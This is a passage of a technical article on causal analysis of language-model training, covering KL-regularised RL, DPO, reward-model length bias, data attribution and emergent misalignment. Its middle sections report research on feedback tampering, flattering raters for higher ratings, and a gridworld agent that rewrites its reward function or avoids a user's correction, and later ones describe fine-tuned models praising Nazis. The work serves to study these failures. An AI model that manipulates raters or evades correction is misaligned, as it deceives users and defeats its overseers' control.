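We can also combine this change in training with counterfactuals about a single occasion. Suppose that, under the original rewards, a Gumbel-max sampler chose the whole response in one draw and the user received C. If C's reward had been 1 and the noise had been the same, the user would still have received C with probability 0.29/0.53, or about 55%.

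*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. The comparison is helpful if we remember that the developer chooses how strong this "evidence" is. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward.

The formula applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out. Suppose a correct program earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, and β is 0.1. Under the formula, training multiplies the odds of a correct program by e^10, or about 22,000. A model that succeeded 1% of the time before training would then succeed more than 99% of the time. The relative frequencies of different correct programs would stay the same, since they all earn the same reward.

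### Why real training departs from the formula

The training algorithm and the seed do not appear in the formula because the optimum does not depend on them. Real training may not reach the optimum, because a network has to use one set of parameters for every prompt and learns from a limited sample of responses.

The penalty is another source of error. There are far too many possible replies for a program to compute the KL divergence exactly, so it estimates the divergence from the replies it samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that an estimate can be correct on average and still push the parameters in the wrong direction.

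The simplest estimate of the penalty is the log-ratio of the new and reference probabilities for each sampled reply. Adjusting the parameters changes the average penalty by changing both these log-ratios and how often each reply occurs. If the program adds the estimate directly to its loss function (the quantity that training minimises), it accounts only for the change in the log-ratios. Those changes cancel out on average because the probabilities always sum to 1, so on average the penalty does nothing to keep the model near the reference model. Subtracting the estimate from the reward avoids this mistake.

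GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, adds a different estimate to the loss. Shah and colleagues show that this also gives the wrong gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the parameters). *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies several implementations that do not produce the intended gradient.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, varying only the strength of the penalty and how the program applied it. Adding the log-ratio to the loss made training unstable at several penalty strengths. Subtracting GRPO's estimate from the reward made training collapse, while GRPO's own version was stable despite its error. Models trained with the correct gradient performed better on mathematics and on college science questions, which were not part of the training. The algorithm is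 therefore a cause of the model's behaviour even when the reward and reference model stay the same.

Training can also make a model's responses less varied. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes this to the direction of the divergence in the objective, which penalises a model heavily for writing responses that are rare under π* but only lightly for leaving some responses out. In the example with three responses, the ideal model scores 1.03 on the objective. A model that never gave response A, but gave B and C in the right proportion to each other, would score 0.83. If training gets stuck there, the model never gives response A, although the formula gives it a probability of 0.18.

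The ideal result can also have little variety. With β at 0.1 instead of 1, the formula gives response C a probability above 99.99%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure towards low variety comes from maximising average reward, and that the penalty only opposes it and needs careful tuning. A model may therefore become repetitive because optimisation was imperfect or because β is too small, and better optimisation will not help in the second case.

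All of this concerns how well training maximises the reward it gets. The reward model may also score responses for reasons its developers did not intend.

### Changing the reward model after training

Suppose the developer deploys the assistant from the table and then finds that the reward model overrated response C. She corrects the score from 2 to 1. The assistant still gives C with probability 0.53, because the reward model affected its replies only through θ, and θ has not changed. To get the probabilities in the last column, she has to fine-tune the reference model again with the corrected reward.

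The answer is different if the deployed system also uses the reward model to select responses. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. If two responses tie, the system picks one at random. The table shows the effect of the correction with and without this selection step.

| System | Reward for C in training | Reward for C at run time | A | B | C |
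|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 2 | not used | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| One response, retrained | 1 | not used | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Best of two | 2 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Best of two | 2 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

With best-of-two sampling, the correction takes effect immediately but only partly. The parameters still reflect the old reward, so C remains the most common response. A causal graph of such a system needs separate variables for the reward model during training and at run time, even if both are copies of the same file.

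Reward can also be used at run time in ways other than best-of-N. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) applies the fine-tuning formula when choosing a response, so the reward can influence the output without changing the parameters.

Hahm and colleagues used a reward model both to select among a language model's replies and to train the model through reinforcement learning. With best-of-N sampling, the share of replies mentioning "AI" rose from 20% for a single response to 60% for the best of 16, while the language model's parameters stayed the same. Removing the selection step would return the share to 20%, but removing the reward model would not change the version already trained with reinforcement learning.

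### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. To see how it works, rearrange the fine-tuning formula to get the reward from the probabilities:

r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater's choice depends on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for each and cancels out. The probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is then

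σ(β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β log[π(y′) / π_ref(y′)]).

DPO adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this expression. Hahm and colleagues say it implicitly optimises the same objective as reinforcement learning with a reward model.

The causal graph is shorter, with an arrow from the comparisons straight to θ. Researchers still calculate an "implicit reward" from the trained model with the rearranged formula. In the table, for example, response C went from 0.2 to 0.53 and response A from 0.5 to 0.18. The two log-ratios are 0.97 and −1.03, and their difference of 2 is the original difference in reward. But this implicit reward is a result of training, and there was no reward model the developer could have changed beforehand to get a different θ.

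She could instead have changed the comparisons. A reward of 2 for C means that raters prefer it to A 88% of the time and to B 73% of the time. Lowering the reward to 1 means that raters prefer C to A only 73% of the time and are evenly split between C and B. With enough comparisons and perfect optimisation, this change would have the same effect under DPO as under reinforcement learning. In real training the effects can differ, because DPO learns from a fixed set of recorded responses, while reinforcement learning samples new ones during training. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, both methods raised the share of replies mentioning "AI" to nearly 100%.

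### When influencing the feedback pays

A reply can also change the judgement of the person who rates it. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, warn that badly designed training could encourage feedback tampering, in which a language model manipulates people into giving it more positive feedback.

Causal influence diagrams help to show when such behaviour could increase an agent's utility. They extend ordinary causal diagrams by marking one or more variables as decisions and others as utilities, which the agent tries to maximise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if its choice of decision would still matter to the expected utility when the decision could affect the utility only through X, with everything else held as it was. The paper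 also proves that a single-decision diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility.

Suppose developers train the assistant on users' ratings, and the user is the one who is certain about the Great Wall. The decision is the reply, and the utility is the rating. One path from the reply to the rating runs through what the user learns, and another runs through how flattered he feels. If a plain correction gets 3 stars on average and the same correction with a compliment gets 3.5, the compliment adds half a star. If agreeing with him gets 4 stars, the false reply gets the highest rating.

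We could not get any of these numbers from the diagram alone. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) stress in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a path shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, the raters might ignore compliments. If the diagram is correct and has no path, there is no incentive.

The analysis also assumes that the agent chooses replies that maximise the expected rating. This can be a reasonable approximation even if the agent doesn't understand flattery. If some sampled replies contain compliments and get higher ratings, reinforcement learning will make compliments more common. But if the model never produces a compliment during training, it may not learn to use them. Once the parameters are fixed, the deployed assistant may keep flattering users even if nobody collects ratings any more.

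A fixed reward model removes the path through the user's feelings, because it scores replies during reinforcement learning without any user reading them. *Agent Incentives* suggests a similar design for a system that recommends posts. Rewarding the system for actual clicks could encourage it to change users' opinions so that they click more. The path through changed opinions would be removed if the reward were instead the clicks predicted by a separate model of the original user.

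Kenton, Kumar and colleagues show that this depends on where the separate model came from. If its training data recorded how people behaved after posts had influenced them, a change in how people respond to influence would change the model's predictions, and through them the system's policy. The ordinary diagram omits this path because the path runs between mechanism variables. They conclude that ordinary diagrams are reliable only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

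Reward models trained on human comparisons violate this condition by design, because they learn what the raters like. If the raters disliked compliments, the same process would produce a less flattering assistant. So training still adapts the replies to human weaknesses, even though no reply written during reinforcement learning can affect a rater.

The conclusions drawn from a diagram also depend on which parts of the system it treats as agents. Some reinforcement learning algorithms train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts their reward. If the diagram treats only the critic as an agent, the system seems to have no incentive to influence the reward, because the critic only tries to predict it accurately. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues point out that the actor and critic together do try to influence the reward, and that treating both as agents avoids the mistake.

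Everitt, Hutter and colleagues compare several ways to remove the incentive to tamper. In their example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area but have mistakenly rewarded rocks. If the agent walks past the user, she corrects the reward function. The agent can also reach a place where it can change the reward function. The table shows what an optimal agent does under each design.

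| How the agent evaluates its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Changes the function to reward both, then collects both |
| By its current reward function, anticipating how later changes will affect its actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current reward function, ignoring later changes | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
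| By the reward function the user intended, using her correction as evidence | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

These results depend on further assumptions, including that the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the environment. If it did, an agent might change its own reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The last design also depends on a correct model of how the user's corrections relate to what she wants.

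Another design scores the agent with the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a safe, fixed policy. For the Great Wall assistant, a comparable approach would predict how the user would have rated the reply if a plain conversation had shaped his judgement. This requires a good model of the user, and a counterfactual about a person is much harder to compute than one about a sampler. *Alignment of Language Agents* notes that the proposed solutions are difficult to implement or can limit the user's ability to correct a faulty reward.

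It also suggests having someone other than the user evaluate the conversation. Complimenting the user's curiosity would then affect the rating less, because the compliment is not addressed to the evaluator. But the evaluator still reads the reply, so a false answer that sounds convincing could mislead them too.

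## What a reward model responds to

Reward models often give longer replies higher scores. The reward model may be responding to length itself, or to completeness if longer replies tend to be more complete. A developer who trains an assistant on these scores needs to know which, because padding a reply raises its score only if the reward model responds to length. The raters whose choices trained the reward model may likewise have been responding to either length or completeness.

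### A graph of one comparison

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the same prompt. The mechanisms are:

X = f_X(B, U_X)

Y = f_Y(X, U_Y)

F = g(X, Y)

L = f_L(B, X, F, F′, U_L)

B is the rater's background, including expertise and aims. X is the prompt, Y is one of the two replies, and F lists that reply's features, such as length, tone and quality. The other reply, Y′, has its own noise and features, F′. The label L records which reply the rater preferred. An arrow runs from B to X only if raters write their own prompts.

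If raters care only about quality, the causal graph has no arrow from length to the label. Length and the label can still be correlated, because the prompt and the noise in Y affect both length and quality. A reward model trained on the labels may then use length as a stand-in for quality.

Raters may also prefer long replies simply because they are long. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) cites studies in which people often preferred the longer reply even when the content was the same. If so, length is a real cause of the label, and a reward model that rewards it has learned the raters' preferences correctly. Researchers still tend to call length "spurious", meaning that it should not count. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes an arrow from length to the label in its graph, and explains in a footnote that "true" causality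 means what the user believes to be true. Causal analysis can show whether length affects the label, but the developer has to decide whether the reward model should count it.

Nobody can change a reply's length without changing its text. Adding facts and adding filler both make a reply longer, but they affect quality differently. The effect of length therefore has no definite value until someone specifies how to lengthen the reply.

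### When comparisons identify preferences

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions under which recorded comparisons identify what raters would prefer:

1. Consistency: the recorded label is the one the rater would give to that prompt and pair of replies.
2. No unobserved confounding: the texts that raters see are independent of what they would prefer.
3. Positivity: every prompt and pair of replies has some chance of appearing.

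If L(x; y, y′) is the label a rater would give to replies y and y′ to prompt x, the conditions imply

P(L(x; y, y′) = 1) = P(L = 1 | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′).

The right side describes the records, while the left side describes what would happen if a developer chose the texts and showed them to a rater drawn at random.

No dataset contains every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace positivity with two weaker conditions. Rewards must depend on the text only through a limited set of features, and every combination of those features must be possible. The data then also identify preferences between replies nobody has rated. The features must include properties of the prompt, because the best length for a summary may be wrong for a story.

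One experiment tested what happens when two features rarely occur separately. Each reply in the dataset had scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. The researchers created labels from a reward that weighted truthfulness at 1/4 and instruction-following at 3/4, then trained reward models on data with different degrees of correlation between the two scores. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training data and on pairs with a negative correlation.

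| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

When truthful replies nearly always follow instructions too, a reward model with the wrong weights fits the training data almost as well as one with the right weights. An ordinary test set would hardly reveal the problem, since accuracy in the middle column falls by less than two points. Unlimited data would solve it, because every combination of scores still occurs. The full dataset has a correlation of 0.63.

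More data would not help in the most extreme case of confounding that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged the helpfulness of replies to ordinary requests and the harmlessness of replies to prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version extended with artificial labels for the missing combinations, and varied how often the rater's aim matched the type of prompt. When it always matched, all three of their reward models scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%, even though the models received the rater's aim as an input.

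At lower match rates, a model with a separate output for each aim did better than one that took the aim as an extra input. Training the model's internal representation not to reveal the aim improved results further. In practice, developers rarely know a rater's aim. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove this confounding, but the result would still be an average over people who want different things.

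### Rewriting a reply twice

With a reward model, a researcher can change a reply and score it again without asking any raters, but it is hard to change one attribute and nothing else. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reply, then corrects for unwanted changes introduced by the rewriting.

Suppose they want to know how much a reward model responds to whether a film review starts with a vowel. It should not respond at all. They add typos to the reviews that start with a vowel, so that the two properties go together, and ask GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it starts with the other kind of letter. GPT-4o also corrects the typos, although nobody asked it to. The method has three steps:

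1. Rewrite the reply to reverse the attribute.
2. Rewrite the result to restore the attribute.
3. Compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original.

The paper gives these scores for two of the reviews:

| Review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

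Comparing the two originals suggests that a vowel lowers the score by 2.4. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the first review and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. Comparing the two rewrites of each review gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, an average of −0.05. Both rewrites of the first review have correct spelling, so the typos no longer affect the comparison. In the second review, "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend" and then "My ex-girlfriend", so both rewrites contain the unrequested "ex-".

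The proof needs two assumptions. The rewriter's incidental changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and they must add to the score separately from the target attribute. Let a(1) and a(0) be the part of the score due to having or lacking the attribute, and b the part due to incidental features. For a reply that has the attribute, one rewrite gives

[a(1) + b(original)] − [a(0) + b(first rewrite)],

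which includes the effect of the incidental changes. Two rewrites give

[a(1) + b(second rewrite)] − [a(0) + b(first rewrite)],

and the two b terms cancel on average. If only the second assumption fails, the method still measures an average effect of the attribute, but on text in the rewriter's polished style.

As Reber and colleagues added typos to more of the words in reviews that started with a vowel, the estimates from the originals and from single rewrites became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. They also treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model, since length should barely affect whether it judges a review positive, and made length and positive sentiment increasingly correlated in the data. Comparing the originals gave a large false effect of length. Both rewriting estimates stayed near zero, and only the single-rewrite estimate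 drifted downward as the correlation grew.

These tests support the method for errors that occur in both directions, such as corrected typos, but other errors depend on the direction of the rewrite. When GPT-4o made one reply more negative, a list of what a criminal justice degree "is able to" provide became a list of what it "is unable to" provide. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 after the second rewrite. Both rewrites changed the factual claim along with the sentiment, so the double rewrite counts the whole drop as an effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and adjusting the instructions, and they acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality is subjective.

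For several leading reward models, the double-rewrite estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than the estimates from comparing original texts. Reber and colleagues conclude that the length bias reported for reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including length bias. Its length bias had fallen by less than it first appeared, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

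### Penalising a link between length and score

Wang and colleagues try to train the reward model to be counterfactually invariant, meaning that its score would stay the same if only an unwanted attribute changed. Checking this directly would require pairs of replies that differ only in that attribute. They instead group replies by the attribute, for example by similar length, and add a training penalty when the distribution of scores differs between groups.

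They call equal distributions a necessary but not sufficient condition for invariance. Whether the condition is necessary depends on their graph. Suppose 80% of long replies and 40% of short ones are good, and a reward model gives every good reply 1 and every bad reply 0. Changing length alone would not affect its scores, so it is invariant to length. But long replies score 0.8 on average and short ones 0.4, so the penalty would push the model to underrate good long replies. Equal distributions are necessary only if nothing else, such as the prompt, links length to quality.

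Wang and colleagues also tried a conditional version that applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected replies. In the example, the conditional penalty would be zero if raters chose every good reply and rejected every bad one.

They tested both the unconditional and the conditional penalty on agreement. The prompts contained a question, a suggested answer and a remark that the user was unsure. In the training data, 80% of preferred replies and 20% of rejected ones began with "Yes, you are right." After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, 92.67% of test prompts had the phrase in all 50 sampled replies. This fell to 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. The suggested answer was always correct, so the test measures how often a model repeats a stock phrase, not how often it endorses a user's mistake.

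The conditional penalty did less well on film reviews. Every positive review in the training data mentioned a particular topic, such as acting, and the model had to classify new reviews as positive or negative. Its average accuracy was about 74% with the ordinary reward model. The conditional penalty reduced the topic bias the most but lowered accuracy to about 60%. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy to 88% but removed less of the bias. Wang and colleagues do not explain this trade-off.

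### Training on edited replies

The penalty works only for attributes that a developer has thought of. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) start instead from the attributes that should affect the reward. For each question, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lists these attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one attribute, and the reward model is trained to prefer the better version.

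An answer that becomes clearer may also become longer, so these pairs alone could still teach the reward model to prefer longer answers. Srivastava and colleagues therefore attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the reward model learns not to prefer one because of its length or format.

With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the base model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.22% to 87.84%. An earlier method of adding training data scored 82.54%. With another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, the advantage over that method was only about 1 point. The Gemma version was also more accurate than the models it was compared with under 21 of 23 kinds of edit that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. These tests change the input directly and the reward model was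 not trained on them, so they are good evidence that it responds less to features that should not affect its scores.

The supporting theory is less convincing. It assumes that causal attributes never affect spurious ones, so improving clarity could not change length. But Srivastava and colleagues justify the tied pairs partly by saying that such effects do occur.

Kim and colleagues study only length. They had GPT-4o-mini edit replies in two ways. Some edits changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or removing filler. Others kept the length but made the content worse. They labelled a pair as length-biased if a reward model preferred the longer reply but usually changed its preference when the lengths were made similar. This applied to 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47%. The figure does not describe comparisons in general, because they selected pairs in which the preferred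 reply was clearly longer.

The reversals that Kim and colleagues counted can be consistent with the small length effects that Reber and colleagues found. The two groups studied different reward models, and a count of reversals doesn't measure the size of an effect. If two replies have nearly equal scores, a tiny effect can reverse their order. Kim and colleagues also compare an edited reply with an unedited one, as in the single-rewrite method, so any other change that GPT-4o-mini made would count as an effect of length. Rewriting each reply at its original length and counting the reversals would show how large this error is.

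For each biased pair, they trained the reward model to prefer the reply that had won when the lengths were matched, and they added examples in which the content had been made worse. They then tested the model on real comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter reply. The original model usually chose the longer reply, so its accuracy was only 24.9%. Retraining raised this to 49.3%, which is no better than random guessing. The training removed a strong bias towards longer replies, but this result doesn't show that the model could recognise the better reply.

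Training an assistant with the new reward model still raised its length-adjusted win rate against a stronger model from 19% to 37%, and its replies became a little over half as long as before. Brevity alone cannot explain the gain, because an assistant trained with a rival method wrote replies of similar length and had a win rate of only 12%.

### Splitting the representation

Two methods from 2026 are designed to separate useful from irrelevant information inside the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the model's representation of a reply into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and uses only the causal part to compute the final score. An additional network is trained to predict the raters' preferences from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to prevent that prediction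 from succeeding. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original representation.

This procedure separates information that predicts the labels from information that does not. If length predicts the labels, using it in the causal part improves the score, and training also removes it from the non-causal part. So these two steps do not keep a misleading but predictive feature out of the score. A further penalty on the amount of information in the causal part may exclude some such features, but it applies to all features, whether or not they are causes.

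On datasets that differed from the training data, the method was more accurate than an ordinary reward model, scoring 85.6% rather than 83.0% for mathematics and 62.3% rather than 59.7% for dialogue. Yang and colleagues also added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred replies and 20% of rejected ones in training, then to a random 30% of all replies in the test. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary model and 1.7 points for the new one. It fell by 4.0 points for an older method with a similar limit on information but no split, so the limit may account for much of the benefit.

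Their test for length bias is weaker because they compared different solutions to mathematics problems instead of changing the length of the same one. Long and short solutions received nearly the same average scores. As with Wang and colleagues' penalty, a reward model that measured quality perfectly could fail this test if length and quality were related.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of a prompt from replies to it, using four replies per prompt so that differences in style average out. A small reconstruction error suggests that a reply addresses the prompt. When training the reward model, they use the difference in error between the two replies being compared as an extra signal.

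The decoder's error was smaller for the original reply than for a version with altered style in 87.7% of cases. But the error separated preferred replies from rejected ones no better than chance, so a reply can be on topic without being good. A refusal to help with a dangerous request can also look off topic, and Lu and colleagues switch off the decoder's signal when it conflicts too strongly with the raters' judgments. Combining the signal with the usual training raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%.

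Their theory assumes that features such as length and tone are independent of the prompt. This is doubtful, since a request for a computer program usually gets a longer answer than a request for the date of an event. Similarly, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that tone tends to be formal when the topic is professional.

### What could show a graph to be wrong

All five training methods assume a causal graph, and their main experiments test the resulting reward models. Higher accuracy could come from extra training data, from a limit on information or from the knowledge of the model that wrote the edits. Srivastava and colleagues tested the last possibility by replacing Gemini with a smaller open model, and most of the improvement remained.

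Planting a stock phrase in the data gives a clearer test, because the researchers built that part of the causal graph themselves and so know that the phrase has no bearing on quality. The experiment shows how a method performs if the graph is right, but it doesn't show which features influence real raters.

To test whether length affects the label, a researcher could take replies to a fixed set of prompts, add filler to a random half, and ask people to compare each reply with an unedited alternative. If the filler changed their choices, length or something that comes with filler would affect the label. Using two rewrites would again help rule out incidental changes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise recommend collecting preferences through targeted interventions. The edited pairs in Kim and colleagues' training data can't be used for this test because a reward model labeled them.

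### Is the reward model an instrumental variable?

*Aligning as Debiasing* (Xia et al., 2024) describes the pretraining data and the prompt as confounders of the relation between a language model and its outputs. It uses the reward model as an instrumental variable to intervene on the language model, then uses the difference in reward between the original and altered models to guide fine-tuning.

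An instrumental variable helps to measure an effect when a confounder is unobserved. Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug works but cannot control who takes it. They send invitations to randomly chosen patients. The invitation is a valid instrument if it meets three conditions:

- It changes how many people take the drug.
- It shares no unobserved causes with recovery.
- It affects recovery only through the drug.

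If invitations raise the share of patients taking the drug from 20% to 60% and the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, the drug raises the chance of recovery by 10/40, or 25 percentage points, assuming it has the same effect on everyone.

A score computed from a language model's output cannot be an instrument for estimating the model's effect on that output. The output causes the score, so everything that affects the output, including the prompt and the sampler's noise, can also affect the score.

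The reward function used in training is a better candidate instrument, because it exists before the final output and affects the model's parameters. It meets the third condition if the developer does not also use it to select replies at run time. But a reward model often starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, so the pretraining data, which Xia and colleagues treat as a confounder, may influence both the instrument and the output. That would violate the second condition. Assigning reward functions to training runs at random would fix this.

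Even then, the developer would not need the instrument. Neither pretraining data nor a user's prompt is a confounder here, because pretraining data affect the output only through the parameters, and the prompt does not affect a deployed model's parameters. The developer can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and measure the difference directly. Xia and colleagues' training signal may still reduce bias, whether or not the reward model is an instrument.

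## Measuring what training data did to a model

To ask whether the pretraining text made the assistant repeat the Great Wall myth is to ask about another model, one that never trained on that text. Let D be the training data, z the documents in question, and Y(D, s) a measurement of the model that results from training on D with seed s, such as how often it endorses the myth. The effect of z is

E[Y(D, s)] − E[Y(D without z, s)],

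where each average is over training seeds. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, call this the mean influence. The seed matters because it sets the initial parameters and the order of the data, so two runs on the same data produce two different models.

An average can miss other effects of removing a data point. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. The definition also doesn't specify what, if anything, replaces z. A run without z must train on either less text or other text, and the two can give different results.

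### Why one pair of runs is not enough

Suppose models trained on identical data with different seeds endorse the myth at different rates, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then even if z has no effect, the difference between one run with z and one without has a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the model trained with z endorses the myth in 30% of replies and the one trained without it in 15%, chance could easily explain this 15-point gap.

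Asking each model more often doesn't solve this. If a researcher trains n models on each dataset and draws m replies from each model, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

(2/n) × (seed variance + sampling variance/m).

Collecting more replies reduces only the sampling term. The researcher would need 50 models on each side to bring the standard deviation due to seeds down to 2 points.

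Seeds can matter even more than this. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 repeatedly on the same data, which included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. A system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of each conversation) told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The researchers later changed this to "When roleplaying, be funny!" and asked the models their name. The rate at which they answered "Hitler" ranged from 0% to 90% across models.

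*TRAP* (2026) points out that one pair of models, trained with and without a text, gives an unbiased estimate of the text's effect. This means the errors would average out over many pairs, but a single pair doesn't show how large its own error is.

Using the same seed for both runs only partly controls for training randomness. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models once on each of 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control with the same prompts and seed but harmless replies, and they argue that training randomness therefore cannot explain the differences. Each comparison holds the noise fixed, so it gives the counterfactual for that seed. But another seed might give a different answer, and even an unimportant change to the data might have changed the course of training. Their stronger evidence is that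 the controls showed almost no misalignment across the eight models. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain large effects, though it could still explain small differences between two fine-tuned models.

### The same insecure code for a different purpose

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered what they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Dubiński and colleagues describe the original dataset and its two controls:

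| Dataset | User's request | Assistant's reply | Result on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | A coding task | Insecure code | 20% of answers misaligned |
| Secure | The same coding task | Secure code | No broad misalignment |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No broad misalignment |

The secure dataset rules out fine-tuning on coding tasks as the explanation. The educational dataset shows that the insecure code is not enough by itself, since the replies are identical. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns from what the replies imply about the assistant's intentions, and that a legitimate purpose removes the implication of malice. The control doesn't quite establish this, because its users both ask for the insecure code and state a legitimate purpose. A dataset in which users ask for insecure code without giving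 a reason would help separate the two effects.

The result also depends on how researchers measure misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data with seven seeds. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the researchers presented the same questions as material for a class. Seven models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings. The educational data had almost no effect on GPT-4o with either wording. So a finding that a dataset had no effect applies only to the model and prompts tested.

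Other training data can also change the effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the proportion of insecure code made little difference, with 22.3% of answers misaligned at 20% insecure code and 25.0% at 90%.

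*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) found that altering the replies to only 5% of the prompts in both the supervised fine-tuning data and the preference data was enough to teach Llama 3.1 8B traits such as formality or overconfidence.

### Choosing a data mixture

Developers face such questions whenever they decide what to train on. Frauen and colleagues treat the proportions of books, code and web text as an intervention and the model's later performance as the outcome. Filtering is also an intervention. Removing toxic text may disproportionately remove text in dialect, and removing duplicates changes how often a fact appears in the training data. To choose between two mixtures, a developer has to estimate what each would do, whereas testing is enough to measure how often a finished model makes mistakes.

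Retraining a large model on every candidate data mixture is usually infeasible, so Frauen and colleagues suggest trying only some mixtures and learning a function that predicts performance from the proportions. A smooth function fitted to a few mixtures could miss a peak, especially if the developer fits it to an average over many questions. In the insecure-code experiments, misalignment on some questions was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share rose. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this pattern with six seeds at each of three proportions.

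For some questions, a researcher can randomise many documents within one run. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a corpus with 12 groups of 2,810 book excerpts. The researchers repeated the excerpts between 1 and 128 times, depending on the group, and balanced the groups by how well another model predicted the excerpts. Comparing groups within one trained model gives the average effect of repetition on how well that model predicts an excerpt. This works because each excerpt has its own outcome. It would not work for the Great Wall myth, where every document that repeats the claim may affect the same answer.

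### Memorisation without retraining

A finished model's training history can also serve as an experiment that nobody planned. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used the fact that a model encounters different texts at different times. They define memorisation of a text x as

Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞),

where Y_c is the log-probability that the model gives the text at checkpoint c (a saved copy of the parameters), g is the training step that used the text, and ∞ means that no step used it. The second term is counterfactual, because the model did train on x.

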